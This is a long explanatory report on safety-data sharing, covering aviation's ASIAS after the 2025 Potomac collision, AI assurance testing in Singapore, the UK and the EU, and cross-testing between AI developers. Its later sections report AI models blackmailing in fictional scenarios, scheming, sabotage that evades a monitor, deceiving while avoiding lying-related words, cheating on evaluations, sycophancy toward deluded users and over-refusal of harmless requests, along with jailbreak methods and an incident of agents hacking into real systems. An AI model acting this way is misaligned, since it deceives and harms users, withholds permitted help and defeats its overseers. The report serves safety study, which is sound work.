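A fall in accidents after 2007 could be due to other safety efforts that overlapped with ASIAS, or to better cockpit equipment. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team had been studying past accidents and introducing safety measures since 1998, and the Flight Safety Foundation describes ASIAS as a spin-off from the team's work. After a Colgan Air crash in 2009, the FAA announced measures to improve pilots' training and performance, and Congress passed an airline safety law in 2010.

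The effect of a single safety measure would be easier to estimate. If the FAA redesigned a route because of an ASIAS study, analysts could compare the rate of warnings there before and after, and check whether it also fell on similar routes that had not changed. ASIAS tracks whether safety measures are working. But fewer warnings would still be only indirect evidence that a measure had prevented deaths.

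The FAA also wanted ASIAS to predict risks before an accident. In 2013 its plan for predictive tools ran to 2018, but by 2021 it did not expect to integrate them fully until 2025. The auditors also found that it still lacked a robust way to prioritise requests for analysis.

### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was on a charted route that passed beneath the approach path. Over the eastern shore, a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach.

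Aircraft had often come close to each other there before. The NTSB collected these counts for the area around the airport:

| Source and type of event | Period | Events | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and ASIAS; the public through open-source software |
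| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically (included in the row above) | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | As above |
| A second radar system: aeroplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on one of two routes | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 | FAA's air traffic arm |
| Flight recorders: traffic advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Flight recorders: resolution advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 78 | Airlines and ASIAS |
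| Pilots' voluntary reports to their airlines | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
| Reports in a public database run by NASA | 1988–2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |

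The largest figure overstates the danger because the radar data do not show when pilots were using visual separation, in which a pilot keeps another aircraft in sight and stays clear of it. Controllers at Reagan National routinely relied on this method. The 85 closest radar encounters are more worrying, though they amount to about one in 11,000 of the 944,179 airline operations in the period. (The NTSB's table gives 0.004 per cent, but the correct share is 0.009 per cent.) Some events probably appear in several rows, so the counts cannot be added together.

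### Why nobody acted on the data

ASIAS had access to the radar data but did not actively monitor them for close encounters, which would have been the most useful analysis of them. The FAA had not used the second radar system for this purpose either. ASIAS supplied the figure of 15,214 only in the days and weeks after the collision.

The indicator that ASIAS did follow could not reveal the danger close to the runway, because the collision-avoidance system suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent to avoid issuing too many unnecessary ones. ASIAS had noticed some risk near bridges further from the airport, but the advisories stopped where the aircraft flew lowest. Traffic advisories continue at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using Reagan National did not record them. The missing advisories also make the airport's below-average rate much less reassuring.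 AI developers could make a similar mistake if they compared how often their safeguards blocked requests, since that rate leaves out the harmful requests the safeguards missed.

The FAA also had no standard definition of a close encounter. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, reported that ASIAS's initial estimates conflicted with later ones. There were 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, but only 85 within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The lack of an agreed definition made it difficult to compare airports or see whether the problem was getting worse.

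Between June 2022 and May 2025, automatic screening picked out risky encounters and sent the FAA's reviewers 874 reports from the area around Reagan National. The reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused mainly on whether anyone had broken a rule. An encounter that complied with the rules could still be evidence that the rules were unsafe.

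Many of the people who could have reduced the risk did not know about it. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and ASIAS's collision-warning data, but it had no access to the radar counts and found no heightened risk of a collision with a helicopter. The Army did not belong to ASIAS, did not request FAA data and did not routinely monitor its helicopters' flight data. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the section of the route where the collision happened exceeded the height limit at least once. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

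Better data sharing might not have prevented the collision, because local controllers had recognised the danger years earlier. They formed a working group after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, the group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The FAA also rejected a proposal to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground. A former quality control specialist at the airport's control tower told the NTSB that management often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns.

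The NTSB's finding on the probable cause centred on the FAA, which had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach path, had not regularly reviewed its routes and the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) adds that air traffic control relied too much on visual separation. The FAA closed that part of the route in March 2025. ASIAS could have given the FAA stronger evidence for closing it earlier, but had no power to make the agency act.

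The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such events, and promptly tell everyone involved after a near-collision or a resolution advisory, while the data still exist. The FAA could build much of the database from its own radar without asking airlines to give up the confidentiality of their reports. Frontier AI developers have no obvious counterpart to radar, because they and their customers hold most records of how people use a model. Even a scheme for sharing information about threats would depend largely on what they chose to report.

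## Public bodies testing deployed AI with companies in Singapore, the UK and the EU

Many hospitals, banks and airports use applications built on AI models bought from outside developers. Public bodies in Singapore and the UK have helped such organisations test their applications, and the EU has passed rules for trying out AI on real people. Participants are unlikely to reveal secrets to competitors, largely because each company tests its own product and nobody combines the results.

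### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions. Some found their own partners, and the foundation matched the others.

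The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and an assistant for investigating money laundering. Sixteen of the 17 were already live, though seven of those were trial versions or open only to selected users. Each had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound. An outside firm had to test the whole application rather than just the underlying model. The foundation reasoned that a hospital can tolerate fewer errors than an internal helpdesk, and that an application has parts besides the model that can fail.

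The pilot tested products in actual use, but mostly under laboratory conditions. The testers relied on historical records, invented questions, simulated conversations and deliberate attacks rather than live production data, and most ran only a few hundred test cases.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. In May 2025 they published a general report and 17 case studies, which describe how the partners chose which risks to test, designed the tests and dealt with problems. Some deployers stayed anonymous, and some testing firms worried about revealing how they attacked an application. Only five of the 17 pairings reported difficulties with confidentiality, privacy or security, while 13 struggled to find or create suitable test data. Secrecy would probably have caused more difficulty if the organisers had asked for the results.

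### The hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that summarises colonoscopy reports and laboratory findings on tissue samples, and follows American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) identifies the underlying model as a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude, meaning one given extra training for a particular purpose.

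The hospital hoped eventually to use the application without a person checking every summary, so it needed a reliable automatic way to find mistakes. It had been using a ready-made score for summary quality. Such a score may weight every fact equally, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the application on about 100 anonymised reports for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers. The hospital changed its instructions to make the model list eight key facts in a fixed format. SoftServe's software compared each fact, and then the recommendation, with the experts' answers. SoftServe had also written the guidelines as code, so it could check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had listed.

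Some recommendations were right even though the application got a fact wrong. For example, guidelines might call for an early return visit if a patient has either one large polyp or many small ones. The application could miscount the polyps and still give the right advice because one of them was large. Checking only the recommendation would miss this error, which could lead to wrong advice for another patient.

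The work took about 30 hours. The hospital and SoftServe kept the error rates confidential, so outsiders can learn how to test such an application but not whether this one is safe. A sample of 100 reports would also be too small to justify removing the human check. Even if the application had made no mistakes, its true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 0.3 per cent after 1,000 reports without a mistake. The foundation acknowledges that 100 reports cannot capture the variety of these documents, and mentions 1,000 as a possible size for a later test.

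### What the pilot found

Ready-made benchmarks were useful for testing general risks such as toxic language, but not for checking answers drawn from a company's own documents. Most testers used language models to grade the answers because people could not read them all. Human experts had to check the models' grading and, as at the hospital, decide what a good answer looked like. Many participants underestimated how much of the experts' time this would take.

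Even a large test could be hard to interpret. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a copy of Changi Airport's chatbot. An AI judge scored each answer from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information. PRISM Eval could then calculate the average number of steps needed to get a harmful answer, but there was no accepted threshold for a chatbot of this kind. Participants in the pilot wanted common standards so that two testers of the same system would reach the same result.

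Rare failures require much larger samples. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts, since the chance of seeing at least one such failure in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. In an article included in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts would give only about a 63 per cent chance. Companies with similar applications could reach 92,000 sooner by pooling their tests, as airlines pool their flight data, but the pilot did not provide for this.

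### The sandbox that followed

In July 2025 the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which allows up to three months for each test. It covers applications but not the underlying models.

The rules on secrecy barely changed. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, results stay with the company and its tester unless one of them asks to share them with a regulator. Participants must publish the application's general design, details of its model, the testing method and how they decided what counted as a good result. Singapore's regulators may observe, but a participant can refuse. Participants do not receive certification or regulatory approval.

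In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which use tools and act on a person's behalf. The kit draws partly on tests in the sandbox, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). In it, IMDA advises companies to examine the steps an agent took as well as the outcome. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies consulted, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. These rivals could help with a shared test method without disclosing how their own products performed.

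### AI Live Testing at the UK's financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, comes closer to real-world testing. In its AI Live Testing programme, firms test AI systems in live markets with real customers.

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* set the entry conditions. An applicant needs a well-developed system that matters to financial services and that it plans to deploy within months. The applicant must have done some testing already, identified the main risks and worked out how to measure them in live use. It must also be willing to share its findings with the FCA and the programme's technical partner, Advai. Companies that supply AI models to the financial industry can apply, so a frontier developer might qualify, but none of the leading ones has been admitted.

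Seven firms joined the FCA's live AI testing in October 2025: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing*. The FCA announced a second group of eight in April 2026: Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, UBS, Palindrome and Scottish Widows, which was also in the first group, according to Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications*. The second group's uses of AI include supporting investors, explaining credit scores, checking identities and detecting money laundering, according to Jones (2026), *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*.

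Before a test, the firm discusses its system and risks with the FCA and Advai, which then assess its plans for testing and monitoring. The firm runs the test itself, and all three evaluate the findings together. Advai, a London company that was also a tester in the Singapore pilot, receives everything that firms submit to the FCA. Advai's staff have signed confidentiality agreements and work on FCA laptops. The company therefore sees confidential information from competing banks, much as a neutral intermediary would, but the terms do not require it to produce combined results.

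### Protection from enforcement, and evaluation

In its original proposal, the FCA (2025) offered firms "regulatory support and comfort". The terms allow it to give a firm individual guidance, or to waive or modify a requirement where appropriate, but they give no immunity from enforcement. A waiver helps a firm that knows in advance which rule would block its test more than it helps one that discovers halfway through that its system has been misleading customers, and that may have to show the evidence to the regulator that can punish it.

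Finadium's *Firms think UK FCA's AI Live Testing could help overcome "PoC paralysis"* reports that respondents to the proposal wanted the programme kept separate from the FCA's supervision. The programme's terms treat firms' information as confidential but do not promise that separation. The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time.

The FCA has not yet published an evaluation of the programme. The terms promised a report towards the end of 2026, but The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) offers examples of good and poor practice. These draw on both AI Live Testing and the FCA's ordinary supervision, so it is hard to tell what the live tests contributed. In one good example, a firm kept a live list of signs that a chatbot user might need a human adviser, according to The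 Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), suggests that the examples indicate what supervisors will look at in future. Lessons from one firm's test could therefore affect competitors that did not take part.

### The EU's rules for testing on real people

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows companies to run real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. They can do this inside a regulatory sandbox, which a national authority supervises, or outside one under Article 60.

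In a sandbox under the EU AI Act, the company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance and writes a report at the end. The company remains liable for harm to other people, but if it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authorities are not allowed to fine it for breaching the act. This is a clearer promise than British firms get from the FCA.

Outside a sandbox, the company must submit its test plan to the national authority that polices products on the market. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The company can run the test for up to six months, and for up to six more if it explains why. It must also be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. This is possible when a lender's system rejects an application, but not when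 someone has already followed a chatbot's advice.

People must freely agree to take part after learning the test's purpose, its expected length and their rights. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. The act waives the consent requirement for some law enforcement tests where asking for consent would make the test impossible. Authorities can inspect a test without warning, order changes or stop it. The company is liable for any damage, and Article 60 does not include the sandbox's protection from fines.

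Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The delay probably gives companies less reason to start formal tests now.

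### What participants can learn about each other

| Scheme | Who sees the test results | What a competitor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot and sandbox | The company and its tester | The application's general design and the testing method, from a published case study |
| AI Live Testing | The company, the FCA and Advai | Who is taking part, roughly what they are testing, and unnamed examples of good and poor practice |
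| EU sandbox | The company and the national authority; the European Commission if the company agrees | The final report, if the company and the authority both agree to publish it |
| EU test outside a sandbox | The company and the national authority | Officially nothing, unless the company lets the public see its entry in the EU's database |

An airline in ASIAS can compare its own rate of warnings with the national average, but a bank in AI Live Testing has no equivalent average. The FCA and Advai could calculate one without naming any firm, though it would mean little if it combined results from a credit score assistant and a money laundering detector. A useful average would require several firms to test the same kind of application and count errors in the same way.

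### What remains unknown about the models

The Singapore and British schemes mainly test applications that companies have built on AI models, and they test them one company at a time. It is unclear how many of those models come from frontier developers. The hospital used Claude, but the airport's case study does not name its model. Reports on the FCA's second group mention small language models and other types of model without naming suppliers.

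A bad result is not necessarily caused by the model. When the hospital's application got a fact wrong, the cause could have been Claude, the extra training, the hospital's instructions or an unusual abbreviation in the report. To separate these causes, SoftServe could have run a model from a competitor of Anthropic on the same reports with the same instructions. That would have compared the models on one task, but still not with real users.

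Testing one company at a time can also hide a weakness that many applications share. Suppose eight companies use the same model, and each finds one serious error of the same kind in 100 test cases. If they expected an error rate of 0.2 per cent, each had about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one, so none has much reason to worry. Together they have found eight errors in 800 cases, when they should have expected one or two. At the expected rate, the chance of finding eight or more is about one in 4,000, assuming the cases are independent.

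The FCA expects firms to understand how far they depend on a single supplier or model, according to The Paypers. But a bank cannot work out the industry-wide risk without knowing which models its competitors use. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, acknowledged in October 2026 that testing individual applications could not deal with every risk, particularly in cybersecurity, CNA reports. Singapore is also exploring, with Microsoft, access to frontier models for safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*.

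As a small first step, regulators could record the name and version of the model in every test, along with a few standard types of error. They could then look for failures that recur at different companies using the same model, without telling any bank what its competitors had built.

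## AI developers giving rivals access to their models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's AI models for safety problems, then published their findings. Unlike the public programmes in Singapore and Britain, this exercise tested the models themselves, and the two developers named the models in their results. But the tests used simulated users, companies and emergencies.

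### How the exercise worked

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

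Each company tested the other's models through the public API, as an ordinary customer would. But each agreed to relax some of the safeguards outside its own models, such as filters on dangerous requests, because they would have interrupted the tests.

Each company used tests it had already developed for its own models, with few changes, rather than writing a common test plan. The companies exchanged results before publishing on 27 August, to avoid major misunderstandings.

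### What OpenAI found

OpenAI ran four families of tests. The first checked whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, the hidden instructions contained a password and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores.

The second family of tests covered jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each, for roughly 1,200 prompts. Claude was most vulnerable to questions in the past tense. Both Claude models answered when asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked in the past, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

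Claude scored slightly lower than OpenAI's reasoning models on these prompts, but staff who read the failures decided that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord asked for help hiding discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful ways to choose tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure.

In the third family of tests, OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests. OpenAI's models answered far more often, and gave more correct answers and more false ones. On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers.

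Models are hard to rank when they refuse questions at different rates. Suppose one model refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Each is right half the time when it answers, but the second gives more than three times as many answers, both right and wrong. A hospital might prefer the first model and a quiz writer the second. Companies planning a pooled deployment test would have to agree beforehand on how to count a refusal.

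The last family of tests measured scheming, such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on it. OpenAI put the models through 13 simulated tasks, 100 times each. One task gave the model an impossible programming problem, which it could falsely claim to have solved. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, and the two companies' results were almost the same overall. OpenAI warned that a few tasks could dominate the averages. For example, a model that schemes in 65 per cent of runs on one task and never on the other 12 averages 5 per cent, the same as a model that schemes in 5 per cent of runs on every task.

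### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied most on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that simulates the user and the surroundings. The auditor held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, starting from 250 short descriptions of situations. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model was being tested.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse, giving detailed help with requests such as planning terrorist attacks, often without any persuasion. Opus 4 showed some of the same behaviour but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious still. Caution sometimes went too far, with o3 clearly refusing harmless requests in about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models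 began to encourage simulated users who seemed to have delusions.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. However, when they used a different auditor, which chose how to probe each model and ran 50 times on each, o3 behaved no better than the Claude 4 models.

Anthropic's researchers also placed the models in fictional situations where blackmail would serve the model's goals. o3 resorted to it in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to alter the situations for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with the other models' figures. The researchers recommend treating such results as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how often it does.

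### Why the results are hard to compare

Both companies had built tests around their own models' weaknesses. For some of its tests, OpenAI replayed to Claude the messages people had used to mislead OpenAI's models. Claude did well, but those people had not been looking for Claude's weaknesses. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail situations around Claude's known problems.

The technical set-up put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. To let models call software tools, Anthropic's auditor used a text-only method that Anthropic staff had developed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 per cent of all conversations, often by claiming to use a tool and then stopping. In a separate test of whether a model could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of this difference to the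 models' general ability under its set-up, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

OpenAI faced a similar choice when it asked models to act as a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. Its own models accept a special developer message, for which Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of the main comparison. With the message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. The ranking may depend on whether testers run every model under identical conditions or run each as its maker recommends, and a pooled test could report both sets of results.

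Neither company claimed to have produced a precise ranking. That was sensible, although it also spared both of them an embarrassing headline.

### What each company learned about the other's secrets

Through API access, each company learned how the other's models behaved, including which tricks worked on them, but not how they were built. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, argues that such testing shows a competitor a model's abilities, guardrails and failures. The 2025 tests revealed only some of this. With the filters outside the model relaxed, Anthropic could see how readily GPT-4.1 itself would help with a crime, which an ordinary customer might not be able to see. But Anthropic could not see which requests OpenAI's filters would have blocked.

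OpenAI could read Opus 4's written reasoning and published parts of it, but Anthropic could not use any test that required a model's private reasoning. OpenAI noticed that Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with lying even when it was deceiving someone, whereas o3 usually stated its plan openly.

Each tester also gave its rival some of its own knowledge by publishing examples that showed which failures it looked for and how it graded them. Anthropic was already releasing several of its test kits publicly, so it presumably did not consider them much of a commercial advantage.

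Ehsan also raises the risk of distillation, or training a cheaper model on another model's answers. If Anthropic's conversation counts apply to each model, its main auditor collected about 26,000 replies from each. A rival could have bought that many through a normal account, so testing added little to the risk for released models.

### Why unreleased models are harder to share

A rival given access to an unreleased model would learn what the developer plans to release and perhaps when, which is a commercial risk as well as the antitrust risk Felstead raises. Released models are also less likely to produce an unpleasant surprise. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that people had already been using these models for some time.

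The drawback is that the findings arrive late. By the time the companies published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1. The results could still guide work on later models, but users had faced any faults for months.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wants rival developers to test each other's models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports that he raised the idea in July 2026, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. In September he proposed that developers give competitors early API access. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) reports that the competitors would run their own tests, such as checking whether a model helps with biological weapons, and could warn the public about problems the developer had not fixed. Musk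 expected the threat of lawsuits to make developers take such warnings seriously. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he said that xAI's rivals had not accepted the proposal.

Ehsan thinks the threat of lawsuits would instead keep companies away. A developer that receives a written warning and releases its model anyway has created evidence against itself, which it could have avoided by refusing to take part. He concludes that cross-testing will almost certainly have to be compulsory. This may be too pessimistic, since a developer that fixed the fault could use the same records in its defence. Another weakness of the plan is that competitors would profit from delaying one another. Even an honest tester can report a failure that never happened, as the landlord example shows. Someone independent would need to check a warning before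 it went public.

### The proposed cross-testing agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic considered putting their cooperation on a formal footing in 2026. On 21 September The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed that the companies had worked on an agreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, lists the reported terms:

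- The agreement would be legally binding.
- Each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models, to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour.
- Neither would keep the other's data from the tests.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the deal. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, an account of the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, says that lawyers for both sides worked on the deal early in 2026. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded it before July, when OpenAI's unreleased agents hacked into other companies' systems. Both companies declined to comment. Rai describes the negotiations as still under way in September. Ehsan writes that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but his source is a podcast's summary of the coverage.

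The ban on keeping data would directly address distillation, because a company cannot train a model on answers it has deleted. But it could also make the tests less useful. If OpenAI disputed a finding, Anthropic might no longer have the conversation that proved it. OpenAI found its grader's mistakes in 2025 by rereading answers, and a strict rule might leave too little time for that. The companies could solve this by letting a neutral intermediary keep the records for a fixed period. They would also need to define "data" so that testers could keep error counts.

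A binding contract limited to commercial models would have been useful mainly for making the testing regular and settling what each company could do with the results. It would not have given either company much new access.

### Restricted releases for work on real systems

McCann (2026), in *The New Standard*, reports that Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could assess the risks and prepare their defences. The worry was that a general release could do more harm than good, especially in cybersecurity.

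This kind of release can come much closer to real-world testing than the 2025 exercise did. A bank that receives the model can search its own payment software for flaws, and its engineers can check whether each reported flaw is real. A recipient that also develops AI would see a rival's most advanced work before the public did, so the rival would be conceding more than if it allowed tests of a model already on sale.

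Protecting software and measuring a model are different aims. Suppose one recipient confirms 40 flaws in 10 million lines of code and another confirms five in 100,000. The model found 4 flaws per million lines at the first company and 50 at the second, but the difference might come from the quality of the software, the instructions or the staff's skill. To judge the model, someone would also need to know how many false alarms it raised and whether it ever did something its users had not authorised. Recipients could report all of these as counts without publishing their code, though they would have good reason to withhold details of any flaw until they had fixed it.

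OpenAI's nearest equivalent is Daybreak, which also concerns cybersecurity. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it planned to use Daybreak to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal* reports that specialised Daybreak models are available through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to AI models. Customers can use such models on real systems, but that alone does not make Daybreak a joint test.

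The same article describes a deal that brings OpenAI's models to Google's cloud service, where selected business customers can already try some of them. Customers will be able to run small real-world comparisons by giving OpenAI's and Google's models the same tasks from their actual work and recording the errors. Neither developer would need to test the other's model. Most customers probably have little reason to publish the results.

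### Does lending access remove the need to pool data?

Access to rivals' models is largely enough for laboratory tests. OpenAI ran the same prompts on Claude and on its own models, so it had both sets of results and nobody had to combine them. Some comparisons did not require developers to give special access. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a testing company, measured how often various developers' models cheated to get a high score. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

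Testing in pairs becomes unwieldy as more developers join, because each must test every other. Two companies need two sets of tests, while the five American and three or four Chinese companies that Musk wanted to include would need 56 or 72. OpenAI found its half of the 2025 exercise fairly straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues wrote that such coordination takes substantial effort and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They saw more promise in publishing the tests for others to use. However, developers could then train their models on the published tests, deliberately or not.

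Some outsiders can now get much more access to a developer's work than a rival would. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators, who can receive source code and training data when their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Testing a rival's model through lent access does not show how the model behaves with its actual users. OpenAI cautioned that its tests were deliberately difficult and did not represent real-world misbehaviour. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the API rather than ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

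The gap is wider for rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one ordinary conversation out of 50,000, a rival that samples 1,250 such conversations has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing a case. If the developer handles a million conversations a day, its logs would contain about 20 new cases every day, and the rival could not see any of them through API access.

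## Outside testers that serve several frontier AI developers

Frontier developers that would hesitate to show a rival an unreleased model already give such models to outside testers. Several developers often use the same tester. Each developer signs its own agreement with the tester, which reports the results to that developer. The developers need no contract with one another and don't see one another's results, but the tester learns what several competitors are about to release and where each product is weak.

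Government bodies in the United States and Britain test models from several frontier AI developers, as do private companies and non-profits. In 2026 a mistake at Irregular, one of the private companies, let AI models from four developers break into the computer systems of real organisations.

### What developers give government testers

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, as announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both arrangements continue in updated form. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five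 competing developers.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. They frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, presumably because testers can't tell whether a model could answer a question about hacking if it refuses to. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

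The announcement does not explain how CAISI keeps one developer's information from staff who test another's models, or what it may publish. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through a task force of national security experts. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which would keep outsiders away but would not stop someone who had tested two rivals' models from telling one developer about the other's model. The agreements may well contain rules about this. L3Pilot, by contrast, published its rules for hiding each car maker's entries, so anyone could judge the protection.

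Developers may trust a government tester more than a rival because the government has no model to sell. But the government has other uses for what it learns. NIST says the purposes of the agreements include a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's tester, has a similar agreement with Microsoft. It covers ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. UK AISI and Microsoft will also study how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts. This study is the part of these agreements closest to what a deployment test would cover.

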